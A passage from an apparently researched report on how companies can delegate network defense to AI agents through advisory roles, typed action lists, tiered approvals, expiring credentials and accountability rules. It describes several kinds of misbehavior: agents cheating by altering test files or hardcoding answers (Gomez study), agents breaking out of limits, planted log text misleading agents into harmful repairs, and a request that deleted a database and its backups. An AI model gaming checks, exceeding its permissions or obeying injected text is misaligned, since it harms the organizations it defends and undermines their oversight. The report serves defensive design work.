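A company can use an agent's adaptability without giving it direct control by having it prepare or advise a narrower system. The most cautious version uses the language model only during training. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) occasionally asked a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which action to take on a compromised computer. Their learned defender earned a bonus when its action matched the advice, but never more than 0.01 points per step, so bad advice could do little damage. After training, the researchers discarded the language model because they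 considered it too slow and too hard to trust for live use.

In tests on the first two CAGE contests, with two attackers each, the defender with advice outscored one trained without it in all four settings, although in one the scores were close, at −28.6 and −30.4. Tholl and colleagues similarly used a language model as a teacher. Their defender learned a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner than without the teacher, but its final performance was about the same.

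Once trained, these defenders respond in milliseconds without a language model. But they are as fixed as any other learned defender, with the same list of actions and the same trouble with unfamiliar attackers. The language model makes them cheaper to train, which helps a company that must retrain whenever its network changes.

An agent keeps more of its adaptability when it writes the settings for a firewall or router. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) presents a team of agents that does this after an attack. One suggests a defense, another turns it into commands for real devices, and a third criticizes the commands. The system then applies the commands to an emulated copy of the network that runs the manufacturers' own software, and repeats the original attack. It rejects any change that fails to hinder the attack or that breaks basic connectivity.

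With GPT-5.4 mini, 46.7% of the proposed changes passed both tests, compared with 10.7% when a single agent with the same model and tools did all the work. Frydman and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the improvement to dividing the work into roles and the rest to the criticism. More than half of the proposals still failed, but they failed in the emulator without interrupting anyone's service, and people decide whether to install the changes that pass.

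This arrangement gives up less predictability than the others. A firewall rule works the same way every time, whoever wrote it, and an engineer can read it and delete it. But the quality of the rule depends on the tests. COHORT checks connectivity by sending a simple signal to another computer and requesting a web page, so a rule that blocked all incoming mail could pass. The attacker in the tests also followed a script and never adapted to the new defenses. Even against this attacker, the benefit leveled off after four defenses, which together cut the attack's successful steps by about half.

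An advising agent can also decline to answer. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a model's proposed actions are consistent. If they aren't, the system holds them back and gathers more evidence, for example by trying the actions in a digital twin, a software copy of the network. On logs from four public datasets, it shortened recovery by up to 30% compared with leading models. An operator can make it more cautious by requiring more consistency. However, a model can be consistently wrong. An attacker who plants a false explanation in the logs could lead the model to propose the same bad repair every time.

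Combining two systems can introduce faults that neither has alone. Rice and colleagues let a handwritten rule override KEEP in CAGE 4. By KEEP's measure, 65% of the rule's restores were justified, compared with 46% of KEEP's. But the combination did no better than KEEP alone, even when the rule waited for KEEP's agents to finish their current actions. When the rule didn't wait, the score fell by 333 points, almost entirely because of the penalty on restores. A rule whose actions are more often justified can therefore still make results worse if nobody has worked out when it should override the other system.

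Hybrids that rely on human approval are also too slow to stop an intrusion already under way. For the mail server, it would make sense for the filter to drop the suspicious connection at once and for the agent to investigate it overnight. By morning, the agent could have a tested exception for the supplier's script ready for the engineer to approve.

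## What can be delegated when the possible actions cannot be listed?

A company can't approve each of an agent's actions in advance, but it can limit the harm they do. These limits reduce the adaptability that makes an agent worth using, so the right limits depend on which machine is at risk. Someone must also be accountable for what the agent does within those limits.

### Approving a goal instead of actions

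When a company approves a playbook, it approves every step it contains. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends the same approach for people. It advises organizations to designate staff who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. In this delegation by action, whoever approves an action knows what it does and can test it beforehand.

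To delegate by goal is to give an agent an objective and a set of permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber agency, describes people setting both while the agent acts. The company with the mail server would approve an account for the agent and an instruction to keep the server secure. By approving them, it would accept every action the account allows, including those nobody there has thought of.

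The permissions are the more important half of that approval, because only they limit the worst case.

### Reviewing every step or none

One way to regain control is to have a person approve each step as it comes up, but this loses the benefit of autonomy. Checking too rarely lets errors build up unnoticed. Dotterrer and colleagues describe this trade-off for people who direct attacking agents, and defenders face it too.

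Suppose the agent takes 30 steps to investigate the strange connection and contain an intruder. If a person spends five minutes approving each step, the job takes two and a half hours, longer than the automated attacker took in Nyberg and colleagues' test. If nobody reviews the steps, the agent may finish within minutes. But if each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error that later steps build on, about one run in four will contain an error (1 − 0.99^30 = 26%). An engineer who finds the mail server offline in the morning would have to reconstruct 30 decisions from a log.

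Most of those steps probably only read data. If 27 of them search logs and three change the network, an engineer who reviews only the changes has 15 minutes of work. Dotterrer and colleagues also suggest that agents could flag decisions they are unsure about. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries add that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent. If both proposals were followed, the agent could ask for extra approvals but couldn't exempt itself from the required ones.

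### PocketAgents and the typed list

The strictest design gives the agent a short list of actions and a typed form for requesting them, in which each field accepts only one kind of data, such as a network address or a yes-or-no answer. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) builds a system of this kind and tests it against a simulated ransomware attack.

Each agent in the system consists of three files. A manifest lists the permitted actions, the fields of the report form and the search limits. A prompt gives the investigation procedure, and a context file describes the network, including which services are normal there. When an alert arrives, the agent searches a read-only set of records and submits a report on the form. Ordinary software then checks that the report has the required fields and requests a permitted action. If the report passes and confirms an attack, the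 software carries out the action, so the language model never controls the firewall directly.

Barbieri and colleagues tested two agents on a small emulated company network. One looked for the server the attacker was using to direct the malware, and the other looked for stolen data leaving the network. The only action either agent could request was to block a particular address and port (the number that identifies a service at that address). Each agent ran three times with each of three models, for 18 trials in all.

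| Model | Valid blocks | Rejected reports | Decisions not to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 1 |

All 13 valid blocks contained the attack at the first computer, and the attacker stole no files. The blocks came between 26 and 76 seconds after the agent received its first prompt. In the other five trials, the attacker took over seven computers and stole four files.

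The software rejected four responses because their final answers lacked a completed report. In three, GPT-4o mini wrote its analysis as ordinary prose instead of filling in the report. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight reports during the investigation but left the report out of its final answer. The software accepts only a final report because the agent may have revised its conclusions since an earlier one. This rule is reasonable, but it makes the system fail open, so a missing report can let an attack run to completion. A company could have the software ask for the report again, then alert an engineer if the second attempt fails.

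Even a short list of actions leaves room for judgment. In one trial, harmless monitoring traffic and the attacker's traffic were going to the same outside address on different ports. The agent blocked only the attacker's port, whereas a simple rule blocking the address would have cut off the monitoring too.

The list limits the kind of action but not its target. The older internet format has about 4.3 billion possible addresses, each with 65,536 ports, so a list with one entry still permits about 280 trillion different blocks. Barbieri and colleagues therefore also want to check that the target appears in the records the agent searched. They applied this check only after the trials, and all 13 blocks passed. It would stop an agent from blocking an invented address, but not from blocking the supplier, whose address is in the mail server's log. They expect that planted text could mislead their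 agents in this way and that the manifest would limit the damage, but they didn't test this.

These trials can't measure how often the agents would block something harmless, because every trial contained an attack. This is the most important gap, since wrong containment was the main failure in OpenSec and in Nyberg and colleagues' test. The trials also didn't compare the agents with the same models working without the form. Even GPT-5.2's six successes in six trials are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

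On the mail server, a typed list would let the agent block the unfamiliar address but not repair the username flaw. The list would also rule out the best response to the broken script, which is to write to the supplier, unless somebody had included that action.

### Grading, expiry, approval and track record

A longer list needs different rules for different actions. *Careful adoption* recommends classifying an agent's actions by likely impact and whether they can be undone. It suggests requiring several agents to agree when the stakes are moderate, and a person to approve as well when they are high. The company's rules might look like this.

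| Action | Worst likely result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mail server's logs | The agent reads planted text | The agent |
| Block one address for ten minutes | The supplier's mail is late | The agent |
| Isolate one laptop for an hour | One employee can't work | The agent, if a second agent agrees |
| Patch the mail server | Mail stops or becomes corrupted | An engineer |
| Restore last week's backup | A week of mail disappears | An engineer and a manager |
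| Change alert settings or delete logs | Nobody notices the next intrusion | Nobody, because the agent has no access |

This keeps much of the agent's ability to adapt while investigating, but makes it slowest where an attack would do the most harm. If both agents run on the same model, the second is also a weaker check than it looks, because a false explanation planted in the logs could fool both. The company also needs to limit the combined effect of the agent's actions. Without a rule that it must release one laptop before isolating the next, an agent allowed to isolate any single laptop could isolate all eight.

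Expiry can apply to an action's effects or to the agent's authority. A block that ends after ten minutes limits the effect. The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job is finished, which would stop the agent from using tonight's repair account next week. In either case, someone other than the agent has to control renewal, or the agent could extend the limit itself. However, protection can lapse while nobody is watching. If a laptop's isolation ends at four in the morning while the engineer is asleep, the intruder regains access to the network. Expiry suits brief disruptions better than long intrusions, and it restricts slow work that an agent might otherwise do well.

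Requiring human approval for irreversible steps is harder to apply than it sounds, because whether a step can be undone depends on the circumstances. The company can normally reconnect its login server after isolating it, unless the isolation locks out the only engineer who could do so. Wiping an infected laptop may be harmless unless an investigator later needs the evidence on it. A company can make fewer steps irreversible by changing its systems, for example by keeping deleted mailboxes recoverable for 30 days. The recovery copies have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, since at PocketOS a single request deleted both the database and its backups.

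This rule slows the response when only an irreversible step will work. If an intruder has stolen every employee's password, the agent must wait for an engineer before resetting them all. The engineer also has to check the evidence, because the manipulated agents in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment wrote convincing reports for harmful repairs.

The company can also give the agent more authority as it builds a track record. It might let the agent isolate laptops without approval after 300 correct recommendations in a row. At three recommendations a day, that takes 100 days, and the vendor may replace the model before then. The company would therefore have to keep approving each isolation during the early months, and again after any update that changes the agent's behavior.

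The record also applies only to the task that produced it, so three hundred correct decisions about laptops are little evidence that the agent can patch a mail server. The agencies recommend reducing an agent's authority again when it behaves unexpectedly, and it makes sense to decide beforehand which mistakes will trigger a reduction.

### Letting the agent report a blocked task

Agents with tighter permissions will more often face tasks they can't finish, and in that position agents have sometimes cheated or broken out of their limits. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether giving agents a way to report the problem reduces this behavior.

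Eight models attempted nine solvable programming problems whose automatic checkers or test data were faulty, so a checker could reject a correct solution. A run counted as cheating if the agent altered the test files or wrote in a ready-made answer instead of computing it. Some agents received a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, some received a written policy that prohibited both kinds of cheating, and some received both. Each figure in the table comes from 360 runs.

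| What the agents received | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt against cheating | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both measures in place, the agents solved about as many problems as before, and six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely. The other two were Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with either measure alone than with neither, so a company should test the combination on the model it plans to use.

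Agents used the tool in 16.4% of runs when they had it alone and in 26.4% when they also had the policy. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault. But Gomez offered the tool only on faulty tasks, so nobody knows how often agents would report a fault in a sound one. If faulty tasks are rare, most reports could be false alarms, as with a traffic filter.

The instructions also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, and that sentence may account for part of the effect. The experiment used only nine programming problems, which limits what it can predict about network defense. Still, the remedy is easy to apply and needs no retraining. The agent on the mail server could report that only the supplier can stop the nightly alert, and the company could count that as a finished job. The agent might then give up on some problems that a more persistent one would have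 solved honestly, although the experiment found no sign of this.

### The control deficit and staged deployment

Dotterrer and colleagues argue that agents' abilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them, a gap they call a "control deficit". They say this gap sustains itself. Operators don't trust agents that they can't understand or secure, so organizations delay deployment. The delay leaves them with little of the operating experience needed to write good rules, so the rules come out too strict or too loose. Meanwhile, attackers adopt the same technology without waiting, which pushes defenders to deploy agents before anyone has fixed the original weaknesses.

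This is expert judgment from three months of weekly discussions among researchers at a US military institute, who drew on published work and anonymous specialists. The links are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong they are.

Writing rules for an agent takes experience, which comes from deployment, which in turn requires rules. A company can get around this circularity by deploying the agent in stages. Traffic filters did so through simulation mode, and an agent can likewise start by only investigating, as the one in Banstola and colleagues' study did. The company can then base its rules for isolating laptops on experience with laptops and leave the mail server until later.

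Staged deployment solves only part of the problem, because the early stages are too short to reveal rare disasters and an attacker has little reason to manipulate an agent that can only make recommendations. A trial without incidents is therefore poor evidence that the agent will resist manipulation once it controls the firewall. The loop probably slows responsible adoption most for the largest permissions, where small-scale experience is least informative.

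By November 2026, CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used agents against US government bodies and critical infrastructure. The agency says these tools exploit the same flaws with the same techniques as before, but faster and on a larger scale. The defenses it recommends are mostly familiar, such as patching promptly, limiting permissions and rehearsing response plans, and none of them requires giving an agent control of a network.

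Britain plans to go further with a proposed national "Cyber Shield", in which, according to Computer Weekly, agents would find weaknesses and defend against them "without necessarily needing human intervention". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the system will need reliable and explainable AI, among other things. The government has therefore set the goal before the means to achieve it exist, which fits Dotterrer and colleagues' account.

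The NCSC's blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* also quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A defender whose agent crashes a server has to explain it to everyone who was using the server, while an attacker may simply try another one.

### Who answers for the agent's actions?

In a military unit, the people who might answer for an agent's action are the commander who authorized its use, the operator who configured and supervised it, and the supplier who built it. At the mail-server company, they are an executive, the engineer and the vendor.

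Dotterrer and colleagues point out that existing military rules assume a person is making the judgments. For example, the law of armed conflict requires attacks to be proportionate, and it is unclear how to ensure this when no person weighs an agent's decision. They cite research suggesting that an agent can sometimes act in the spirit of that law without human approval, since it may avoid errors that people make under stress. But even an agent that behaves well can't be held accountable when something goes wrong.

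DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants a human to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it received. This makes the commander or executive answerable by default, which is sensible because that person could have chosen narrower permissions or a simpler tool. Saying that nobody expected the agent's action is a poor defense when six national agencies have told organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

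Others can still share the blame. If the agent deletes the company's mail because the engineer gave it broader access than the executive had approved, the engineer should answer for that. If the vendor's gateway was supposed to refuse deletions but let one through, the vendor should answer for the defect. If everyone did what they had agreed to and the agent found an unforeseen way to delete the mail, the executive who accepted the risk remains responsible. These are judgments about who should answer, whereas legal liability also depends on contracts and local law, and the parties may dispute the facts, as they did over Kiro and PocketOS.

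A person can fairly be held responsible only for what they could have prevented. An engineer who receives hundreds of approval requests in a night can't examine them all, so requiring a signature on each one mostly protects whoever designed the process from blame.

Assigning blame fairly also requires good records. If the agent works through the engineer's account, the log will show that the engineer deleted the mail. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and preventing it from writing to the logs. Blame is harder to assign when agents work in groups, because one may plan an action, another supply the facts and a third carry it out. Each agent's log may look reasonable even if the combined result is wrong.

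### What national cyber agencies ask of deployers

In their May 2026 guidance, the agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

Read strictly, this rules out much of network defense, since a company's mail server is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive. Yet in July, after the intrusion at Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It recommended starting with lower-risk uses and adding autonomy only as confidence and safeguards improve. The two positions are compatible if "low-risk" describes the agent's action rather than the network it protects. An agent could then search the mail server's logs now and isolate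 laptops later, but might never be allowed to restore a backup by itself.

Neither document specifies how much evidence justifies the next stage. The May guidance recommends continuous evaluation but states that existing evaluation methods have serious gaps, so each organization must set its own threshold. In August the NCSC issued interim advice on isolating agents and controlling their access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance is still in development.

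The agencies are more specific about preparing for failure. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with CISA and the National Security Agency, sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test advanced agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, preserving evidence, shutting agents down and checking that containment works before restarting them. Afterward, organizations should coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

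These practices cover significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. If planted text led the agent to shut down the mail server, that would fall outside the definition and count as an attack. At three in the morning, the engineer won't know which has happened. The company therefore needs one procedure for both cases. It needs a way to revoke the agent's credentials immediately, and a filter and playbooks that keep working without the agent.
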